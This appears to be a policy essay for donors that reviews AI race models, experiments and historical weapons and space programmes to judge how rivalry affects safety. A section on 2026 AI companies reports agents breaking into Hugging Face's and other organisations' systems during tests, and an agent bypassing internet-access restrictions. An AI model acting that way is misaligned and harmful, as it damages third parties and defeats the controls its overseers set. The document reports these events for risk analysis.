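The value of µ matters just as much. If µ is 0.5, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk for two uninformed teams from 75% to 50%. If µ is 2, the teams take every precaution even at an enmity of 1, so the risk is already zero and halving enmity can't reduce it. Nobody knows what µ is for AGI, or even whether skill and recklessness trade off in this way. The model also assumes that full precautions remove all danger, which no developer can promise.

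Under the formula, with two uninformed teams and µ = 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.9 lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points, while reducing it from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers it by about 17. Donors may therefore do less good by slightly improving terrible relations than by making the same improvement in relations that are merely poor.

### Why more information can raise the risk

In this model, teams never behave more safely when they know where they stand than when they have no idea, and they usually behave less safely.

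A team that learns it is weak knows that it will probably lose if it is careful, and it has little to fear from cutting corners because an unsafe AI does harm only if the team wins. Strong teams don't make up for this by becoming more careful. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of 0.5, the same as it would have chosen without knowing its own strength, and every other team chooses less.

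Knowing the rivals' capabilities as well can help or harm. A leader that is far ahead can take more care, but two teams that are level will cut precautions to take the lead. Which effect is larger depends on enmity and on µ. At an enmity of 0.5, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge, as the table shows. At an enmity of 1 and µ = 4, full knowledge is much more dangerous, with a risk of 23% compared with 8% under private knowledge. This is because full knowledge creates great danger whenever the top two teams are close in capability, whereas private knowledge does so only if all the teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows.

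Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. They suggested that teams share more about their capabilities when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, and keep them secret when either is high. They also recognized that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

The result may not hold if the sides can respond to each other over time, because secrecy hides restraint as well as how close the race is. According to Gan's 2026 review of recent models, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if their rivals did, but when they can't see clearly whether the rivals have stopped, each waits for the others to give up first.

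### Two governments or a dozen companies

Tomasik suggested that a race between two governments might be better than one among a dozen companies. Two parties can sign a treaty, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating. Such cooperation is much harder among many private developers.

The 2013 model partly supports him, even though its teams can't make agreements. With uninformed teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 92% for twelve. But enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, en, so two governments with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as twelve companies with an enmity of one sixth. It's quite possible that the governments would hate losing six times as much as the companies, because a government may fear for its country's independence, while a company would lose customers.

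Adding teams can also lower the risk. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Tomasik's comparison has a more practical problem. When companies run the leading projects, a race between Washington and Beijing would reduce the number of competitors to two only if each government merged its companies' projects or controlled them closely. Otherwise, the race would add a rivalry between governments to the existing one between companies.

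### The assumptions behind the result

Besides the choice of µ, four assumptions largely determine the percentages:

- There is one winner, and the highest score wins for certain, however small the lead.
- Only the winner can cause a catastrophe. A loser can be as reckless as it likes without hurting anyone.
- Every team feels the same enmity towards every other team, and never more than 1. The model leaves out a government that would rather see a catastrophe than a rival's victory.
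- Each team chooses its safety level once. It can't wait, respond to what others do or make a deal.

The last of these has drawn the most direct criticism. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that arms competitions have no fixed end, and that a one-move model can't show whether the threat of resuming a race would sustain an agreement. The model also leaves out the option not to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), states instead choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a fixed 15% risk of catastrophe.

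### Luck, and losers who also take risks

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the 2013 model but relaxes its first two assumptions. It considers two states and adds luck, so the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. How much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness, m. If one state leads by 0.5, it wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% when m is 6. As m approaches infinity, luck disappears and the model reduces to the 2013 one.

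Luck makes races safer in most cases, because a state won't give up much safety for a small improvement in its odds. It also affects whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is safer. In the authors' main example, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer. The authors expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. If that is right, openness about capabilities would help in the early years of a race and could become dangerous in the last few.

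They illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. This is a good example of a state racing because it wrongly thinks it is behind, but it is weaker evidence for the model because it shows how many missiles the Americans built rather than which precautions they skipped.

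Emery-Xu and colleagues then consider the case where the loser can also cause a disaster, which could happen if both states test dangerous systems during the race. Both states become less careful because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so the 2013 model is too optimistic in this respect. If the two states contribute equally to overall safety and neither knows its capability, at an enmity of 0.9 each chooses a safety level 55% as high as in the original version, except where the maximum safety level of 1 limits the choice.

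They also let states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Assuming that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, they find that a democracy takes more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy, so one government's carelessness makes its rival less careful too.

Enmity doesn't improve safety in any version of the model, and it can have two sources. States may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing is terrible whoever wins. The paper presumes that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. It also expects little corner-cutting in a race to build a slightly better tank, even between enemies. Diplomacy can ease an existing rivalry, but it can't do much about how powerful the technology is. If officials in Washington and Beijing come to believe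 that AGI will bring lasting dominance, enmity in the model's sense could rise even as relations improve.

Their simulations also show that a race can become about as dangerous as possible even when enmity is fairly low, if the race is very decisive or the loser's tests are as dangerous as the winner's. In such a race, a modest improvement in relations might not reduce the danger.

### Leaders, laggards and the option of waiting

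*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), drops the assumption of a single move. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time, partly by luck. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. It can also deploy a weaker version that it understands well, which is safer but less likely to win.

In the 2013 model, a close race is more dangerous when competitors have full information. In this model, the effect of a close race depends on the laggard. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, it holds back, and the risk is lower than if it had caught up. But if enmity is high and the laggard has a usable weapon, it gambles on technology it barely understands, and the risk would fall if it caught up. The paper warns against concluding that other countries should widen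 or narrow the gap between great powers. The same caution applies to American chip controls, which might discourage a Chinese laggard or make it desperate enough to gamble.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they have whenever each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above that the laggard holds back, and above about 20% the leader does too. A technology with a 16% risk per attempt can therefore be more dangerous overall than one with a 21% risk, because states are more willing to use it. Larger safety improvements reduce the danger, and small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states would deploy the technology anyway.

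Reducing enmity has no such side effect. Stafford and colleagues found that higher enmity either increases the risk of disaster or has no effect on it. The danger can disappear, as it does in the 2013 model, but perhaps only at a much lower level of enmity. In one of their examples, a cautious deployment has a 1% chance of disaster. If an attempt with the less advanced technology had a one-in-eight chance of ending the race, both states would be willing to wait until the technology was safe only if enmity were about 0.16 or lower.

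### Prizes and shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies instead of states and estimates how much racing adds to the danger. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a faster laboratory reaches each level of capability knowing less about how to control it. Any laboratory can cause a catastrophe, which destroys the value of all three.

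When the three laboratories race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets every laboratory's research share to maximise their joint profits, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%, so racing adds 69 percentage points. In a less pessimistic version, the risk is 25% with racing and 3.8% under the common rule, a difference of 21 points.

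The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from how companies behave. Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until the model's laboratories chose to race at that speed. The model calculates how much the rule would help if the scenario were accurate, and Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The rule is also extreme because it nearly halts capability research, limiting it to 0.06% of the laboratories' compute. A rule that could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months would reduce the risk from 75% to 47%.

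The model is more useful for explaining why laboratories race. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 points of cumulative hazard (the total danger over the whole period). A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it removes at least 8.3 points. Most of the difference comes from competition for a commercial prize. The rest arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, ignoring the part that falls on its competitors.

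The extra risk comes from the contest to win and from each laboratory ignoring the harm it might do to the others. Each cause makes the other worse, so the contest's share of the risk depends on which cause the calculation removes first. In the 75% case, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%, and it is 44% in the 25% case. Some of the danger would therefore remain even if nobody cared about winning.

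The nearest equivalent to enmity in Gan's model is the prize, which measures how much better it is to win than to lose. If the prize made up a quarter of what the laboratories stand to gain instead of half, the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. More competitors raise the risk, from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four. If just one of the three laboratories slows to the speed set by the common rule, the risk falls only to 57%, because the other two keep racing.

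Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings at once. In the model, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. This is consistent with the 2013 result about information, because a team may panic when it learns how strong its rival is but has nothing left to catch up on if it receives everything its rival knows. In practice, laboratories publish late and incompletely. Their findings also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out, and that omission matters a great deal for a race between countries.

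### What a donor can use

In the three models that include enmity, reducing it never makes a catastrophe more likely. That is encouraging, but it shouldn't count as three independent findings, because the result follows from an assumption the models share. In each one, a competitor cuts corners because it would rather win than let its rival win. Reducing enmity makes the competitor care less about which of them wins, so it has less reason to cut corners. The models show that the argument is consistent and when it would fail.

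The argument would fail if safety precautions slowed development only a little, if skill decided the race regardless of what the teams did, or if the people who choose the level of safety cared only about beating other companies at home. It is strongest where officials choose that level, or where fear of China stops them from regulating the companies that choose it.

The definition of enmity also helps donors choose between projects. Enmity here means how bad each side thinks the other's success would be, so a cultural exchange might make two governments friendlier without reducing it. A believable promise to share the benefits of AGI might reduce it a great deal, even between governments that dislike each other. Projects that publicise how close the two countries are in the race need more care, because the models differ on whether this knowledge eases the race or intensifies it.

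Donors can't use the percentages in these tables to estimate how much the risk falls for each unit of hostility removed. For two uninformed teams, halving enmity lowers the risk by 50 percentage points, 25 points or nothing, depending on a number that nobody has measured. Nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China on this scale either. Donors who need this estimate should look instead at how much safety people actually give up when they compete.

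## Testing the calculation against experiments and past programmes

The closest thing to a laboratory test of the race models is an online experiment from July 2026. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to compete in a short technology race. The results are weaker than the title suggests, but very few experiments have tested this question.

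### A race played for money

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps.

Each round also paid a small amount. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the two players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

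Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, and one who had done so half the time faced half of it. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For a race of nine rounds, the payoffs work out as follows:

| Maximum risk | Expected earnings each, both always Safe | Expected earnings each, both always Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices (from round 2) |
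|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At 10% risk, two players who race recklessly earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 90% they lose nearly everything, yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This is partly reasonable, because a little recklessness can raise a player's earnings considerably. Even at the highest risk level, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would win outright and could expect about 99 units instead of 59.

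Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to how often that person chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. The 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. It was also 69% South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the difference may partly reflect who took part.

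The clearest other pattern was that people responded to their rivals. In the main analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment therefore adds little support for the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model that weak teams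 take more risk.

The main limitation for a donor is that every participant had a rival. Without a group that played alone, nobody can tell how much of the recklessness came from competition. The experiment also didn't vary enmity. Players wanted the £2 but had no other reason to mind if a stranger got it. An experiment in which some players lost more than others when their rival won would come much closer to what a donor needs to know and would cost very little.

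### The evolutionary model behind the experiment

The game comes from a line of models that began with *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Players in these models copy whoever earns more, so successful strategies spread through a population, whereas the teams in the 2013 model work out their best move. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat whatever their rival did last.

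An unsafe player develops s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that makes it lose everything. The setback hurts nobody else. Suppose the race is short and the prize is so large that nothing else matters. Two safe players get 1/2 of the prize each. Two unsafe players also split it, but they finish in 1/s of the time, so per unit of time each expects s(1 − p)/2. Both are therefore better off playing safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, that threshold is 33%.

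Safe behaviour spreads only at a much higher risk. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth s(1 − p), and the safe player gets nothing. Two safe players who meet earn 1/2 each, and two unsafe players earn s(1 − p)/2 each. In a population with equal numbers of both, safe players earn more on average only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% in the same example. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off if all players were safe.

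In the model, carelessness is good for everyone when the risk of a setback is below 33%, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would do harm in that range. They find the same thresholds when a setback also hurts the other competitors. But the model doesn't count people outside the race. That omission is decisive for AGI, because few of those people would accept a 30% risk of catastrophe to get AGI in two-thirds of the time.

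The model's result about timing is more useful. If the prize is far off, income along the way matters more than winning, and safe strategies take over. This supports the earlier distinction between a sprint to AGI and a decades-long contest to adopt AI across industry. Adding competitors favours unsafe strategies, because one unsafe player in a group is enough to beat all the safe ones.

Applying the same two comparisons to the experiment's payoffs over nine rounds gives thresholds of about 13% and 66%. Unsafe choices should therefore have been common at a maximum risk of 60% and rare at 90%, but they were equally common at both levels. Fernández Domingos and Han responded by adding a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. The new version reproduces the broad pattern, though it fits best when players only weakly favour the strategies that earn more. They built this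 version after seeing the data, so it still needs to be tested on new players.

### Games with officials and experts

Simulation games have more realistic players than an online experiment, but much looser rules. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and leading AI companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Facilitators who have run the game many times report that races tend to destabilise the simulated world and that cooperation is crucial to avoiding disaster.

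The choice to block the chips is weak evidence about how people with government experience think. The higher odds of an invasion aren't evidence, because the game's designers or its moderator set them. A similar exercise from the AI Futures Project shows how much the set-up matters. In one session the designers made the US government cautious and competent, and the players paused AI development and won easily. In another they gave those qualities to China, which had less leverage, and the AIs won easily.

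*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a larger series of games run by the think tank RAND. Participants face a national security crisis involving AGI and advise on the American response, with a simulated National Security Advisor leading the discussion. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours. But each session is a two-hour discussion of how to respond to a crisis. Players don't have to decide month after month whether to finish a safety test while a rival catches up, and nothing happens to them if they choose badly. Such games can reveal options that officials hadn't considered, but they can't measure how much safety a government would give up.

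### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air or the sea and destroy all life. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer feared a German bomb too much to stop, so they took the shortcut of continuing the work while the risk was being calculated. This is an unusually direct link between rivalry and risk-taking.

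Accounts differ on what risk Compton would have accepted. The main source is a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* (Today I Found Out) quotes her as writing that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above roughly three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Inside Science) quotes the same threshold. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Scientific American) instead gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller, which looks like a garbled version of Buck's sentence. The historian James Hershberg gives 3 in 10 million in *Enormous Uncertainties* (Atomic Heritage Foundation).

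There may never have been a real estimate of the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, denied in 1975 that such a chance had ever existed, according to Inverse's *Did Oppenheimer Really Worry About Setting the Atmosphere on Fire*. The technical report that Inside Science quotes gives no odds and concludes that the reaction couldn't sustain itself, because it would always lose more energy to radiation than it gained.

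If Compton's memory was right, his threshold was far stricter than the race models would suggest. Although he greatly feared the enemy, he told Buck that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million risk still amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, but it is far below the 50% or 67% in the tables from the 2013 model. However, he was recalling the decision some 17 years later, and because of the calculation's result he never had to choose, so nobody knows what he would have done if the calculated risk had been 1%.

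The Trinity test involved a more ordinary compromise on safety. President Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. The test took place on 16 July 1945, the day before the conference opened, after a night of thunderstorms that could have brought fallout down nearby. To keep the test secret, the army didn't warn people who lived downwind. Germany's surrender in May had ended the race that started the project, but rivalry with the Soviet Union, officially an ally, influenced the timetable.

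### Castle Bravo and Mayak

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The yield was higher because fast neutrons split lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb, and produced extra fuel. The designers had assumed that lithium-7 would play almost no part in the explosion. Fallout reached the people of Rongelap and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died that September.

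Rivalry drove the programme. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb five months after the first Soviet atomic test. In early 1954 the United States was in such a hurry that it stockpiled five hydrogen bombs before testing their design in April. But the mistake about lithium came from a gap in knowledge of the physics, and there is no sign that the designers knowingly skipped a check to save time.

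The real shortcuts were in protecting people. American officials had moved the people of Rongelap away in 1946 for far smaller tests. In 1954 they left the islanders there and went ahead with the test, although the latest forecast showed the winds becoming less favourable. A delay of a few days would hardly have mattered in the competition with the Soviet Union. Misplaced confidence in the 6-megaton estimate and the expense of keeping thousands of people waiting in the Pacific explain the decision at least as well as that competition does.

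Bravo is also a reason to be wary of relying on a calculation such as Compton's. As Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020), the bomb physicists correctly predicted that the atmosphere would not ignite, but they were wrong about how lithium would react. When a calculation puts a risk at three in a million, the chance that the calculation is mistaken can be far larger.

The Soviet Mayak plant, in the Urals, is a stronger case. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government set up a committee to run the bomb project, and Mayak made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. In early 1949 the plant's reactor had to shut down because its fuel channels were leaking. The country had too little uranium to replace the fuel, so workers took out tens of thousands of radioactive fuel slugs and sorted them by hand for reuse. A safer method would have ruined part of the fuel and delayed the bomb.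 From 1949 the plant also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. In September 1957 a waste tank exploded after its cooling failed, and the authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area.

Even here, rivalry doesn't explain everything. The American plant at Hanford was part of the same race and also released radioactive material into the air and a river, but its workers received much smaller doses than Soviet workers did. The Soviet doses may have been larger because the country was behind, as the models would predict, or because it was a dictatorship that used prisoners to build the plant and could hide the results. By 1957 the Soviet Union had had the bomb for eight years, and a neglected cooling system is the sort of failure that also happens in plants with no rival.

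### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

Both sides in the space race lost a crew within three months. On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and a lot of flammable material, and the crew couldn't open the hatch in time. NASA hadn't classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

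The deadline did come from rivalry. In April 1961 President Kennedy asked his vice president in a memo, "Do we have a chance of beating the Soviets" in space, and a month later he committed the country to a Moon landing within the decade. The link between rivalry and the fire is weaker. NASA had used pure oxygen since its first crewed flights because the equipment was lighter and simpler, and years without a cabin fire in flight had made it complacent. The board that investigated the accident found poor design and workmanship, which NASA's programme director had complained about in 1965.

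Secrecy may also have played a part. A Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber in 1961, and the Soviet government hid the accident until 1986. But American engineers had already seen oxygen fires of their own, so they might not have changed anything even if they had known about his death.

Soyuz 1 fits the race explanation better. The Soviet Union had launched no crew for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. All three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz had gone badly wrong, one ending in an explosion on the launch pad. In April 1967 the programme launched Vladimir Komarov on the next Soyuz anyway. His parachute failed and he died on landing. If managers had required a successful uncrewed flight first, the parachute would have failed with nobody on board.

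People in the programme later described pressure from the Soviet leadership, but some of it was about domestic occasions, including May Day and the approaching fiftieth anniversary of the revolution. The programme had also lost its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, the year before. Boris Chertok, one of its senior engineers, suggested in his memoirs that the parachute stuck because a manufacturing error had left the inside of its container rough. So even if hurry explains why a man was on board, it may not explain the parachute failure.

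### Accidents without a race, and caution during one

NASA lost far more astronauts after the Moon race than during it. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart and killed seven people, after engineers at the company that made its boosters had advised against launching in such cold weather. A presidential commission found that NASA had been under pressure to keep up an ambitious flight schedule. Seven more people died on *Columbia* in 2003, and investigators again criticised schedule pressure. The shuttle flew many more missions, so the death counts don't show that racing is safer. But the two accidents show that schedule pressure can lead an organisation to set aside safety concerns even when it has no rival to beat.

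Both sides also accepted long pauses in crewed flight after fatal accidents, even while their rival was still trying to reach the Moon. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no crew for more than 20 months. It redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and stopped using pure oxygen on the launch pad. The Soviet Union waited 18 months after Komarov's death before flying another crew.

The caution didn't last. In December 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the Saturn V rocket's first crewed flight, although some of the rocket's engines had failed on its previous flight. NASA chose this mission partly because the lunar lander was late and partly because it feared that a Soviet crew would fly around the Moon first.

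These cases can't be used to estimate how much rivalry reduces safety, partly because historians are more likely to remember programmes in which something went wrong. They make it likely that rivalry sometimes leads governments to skip tests, particularly when they are behind. They also suggest that visible deaths restore caution for a year or two. That is little comfort with AGI, because a catastrophe might leave nobody able to pause and fix the design.

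### AI companies in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from AI developers, one of which has written the effect of competition into its safety policy. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the version of the 2013 model in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities and the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

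A company might adopt such a rule without caring less about safety, since pausing alone may not help much, as Gan's model suggests. Whether or not it cares less, it will take a precaution when it is well ahead and may not when the race is close.

That summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

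On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

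Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It still released new models on 1 and 22 September.

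These pauses count against the bleakest models, in which a close race leaves almost no room for safety, because two leading companies gave up time while competing hard with each other. But they stopped only after their agents had broken into other people's systems, and most of the early pauses were short or partial. When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The July experiment suggests that people copy their rivals' recklessness, and Altman's response suggests that they may also copy caution.

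Company behaviour is direct evidence about the people who currently make the decisions, but much weaker evidence about what a government would do in their place. A government's enmity could be far higher than a company's, and companies also have to worry about customers, courts and regulators. For example, Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry over the Hugging Face attack.

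Accidents at companies are also harder to hide than accidents in state projects. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. The Soviet government didn't admit to the Mayak explosion for more than 30 years. A military AGI project could classify its accidents too, and then nobody outside would press it to stop. We would learn more about how states behave if an official urged a company to cut short a pause because China was catching up, or if a government laboratory halted its own work after an accident it could have kept secret.

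## Judging how hostility changes what AGI is built for

A government could take every precaution, build an AGI that does exactly what it intends, and still do terrible harm with it. The race models leave this out, because in them a race ends well if the winner's AI works. Better alignment doesn't prevent this kind of harm and could make it worse, since a weapon is more useful when it reliably does what its users intend.

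Hostility could lead to such harm because governments that fear each other may design AGI as a weapon or a means of control, ignore the interests of the rival's people, or attack the rival's programme before it succeeds.

### Weapons and means of control

Tomasik feared that governments would use AI as a weapon abroad and for totalitarian purposes at home, and he thought international conflict would make both more likely. It is easy to see why conflict would encourage governments to use AI as a weapon. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: military and cyber power that nobody can resist, defences against even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. A government on good terms with its neighbours would still want the growth,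 and perhaps the defences, but it would have little reason to use scarce computing power on the military and cyber power or the manipulation tools.

However, an AGI, unlike a missile, can be given a new purpose after it is built. A system that designs better batteries for a friendly government could design attack drones for it five years later. Donors should therefore ask how long an improvement in relations would last, as well as whether it would come in time.

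Hostility may also put AI in charge of weapons that already exist. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear launches, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November would address this danger only if both governments made it more precise.

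The link between international hostility and totalitarian use of AGI at home is weaker. A government may want to watch and control its own citizens even without a foreign enemy, although an enemy gives it a good excuse.

### Whose interests the system serves

Tomasik suspected that builders in a cold war would leave the enemy out of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI follows the wishes people would have if they were better informed. But he also thought that even if the AI started with the wishes of Americans alone, it would act on what they would want if they were more enlightened, and more enlightened Americans would presumably care about Chinese people too. A cruder method, such as carrying out whatever most voters want today, would not correct for leaving the enemy out.

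This reassurance depends on people becoming kinder to foreigners as they learn more, which may not happen. Rendall and colleagues note that philosophers dispute the similar assumption that sufficiently intelligent minds, including superintelligent AI, would converge on the same moral truths.

Governments are also unlikely to order anything close to CEV. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's. Friendly governments put their own citizens first too, so hostility can explain only part of this, but it could be an important part. Suppose an AGI discovers a cancer drug that costs almost nothing to copy. A government that cared even slightly about foreigners would share it, but one that saw its rival's strength as a threat might withhold it even if sharing were free. If AGI makes many things that cheap, whether a government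 wishes its rival's people well at all will matter more than how much it cares about them.

### Attacking the rival's programme

A state that expects to lose the race might try to stop its rival from finishing. Mueller's list of possible targets includes data centres, chip factories, power stations, the AI models themselves and the people who build them. The possible means are missiles, hacking, sabotage and assassination. He also warns against assuming that China would want to attack. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and apply it better. In that case, an attack would destroy what they hoped to copy.

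*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make leaders more willing to attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, it found that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and lasting gains for whoever gets it first. Hostility matters as well as these beliefs about the technology, since Britain has no plans to attack American data centres, however powerful it expects American AI to become. Import AI also points out that telling officials how powerful AGI could be might make war more likely, which is close to Tomasik's worry about publicising arms races.

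Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's programme. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a visible intelligence explosion could frighten leaders into taking a similar risk.

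The history of attacks on nuclear programmes supports their doubts. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964, but decided against it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

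Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Together with the defence that Dan Hendrycks later wrote with Adam Khoja, the argument runs as follows:

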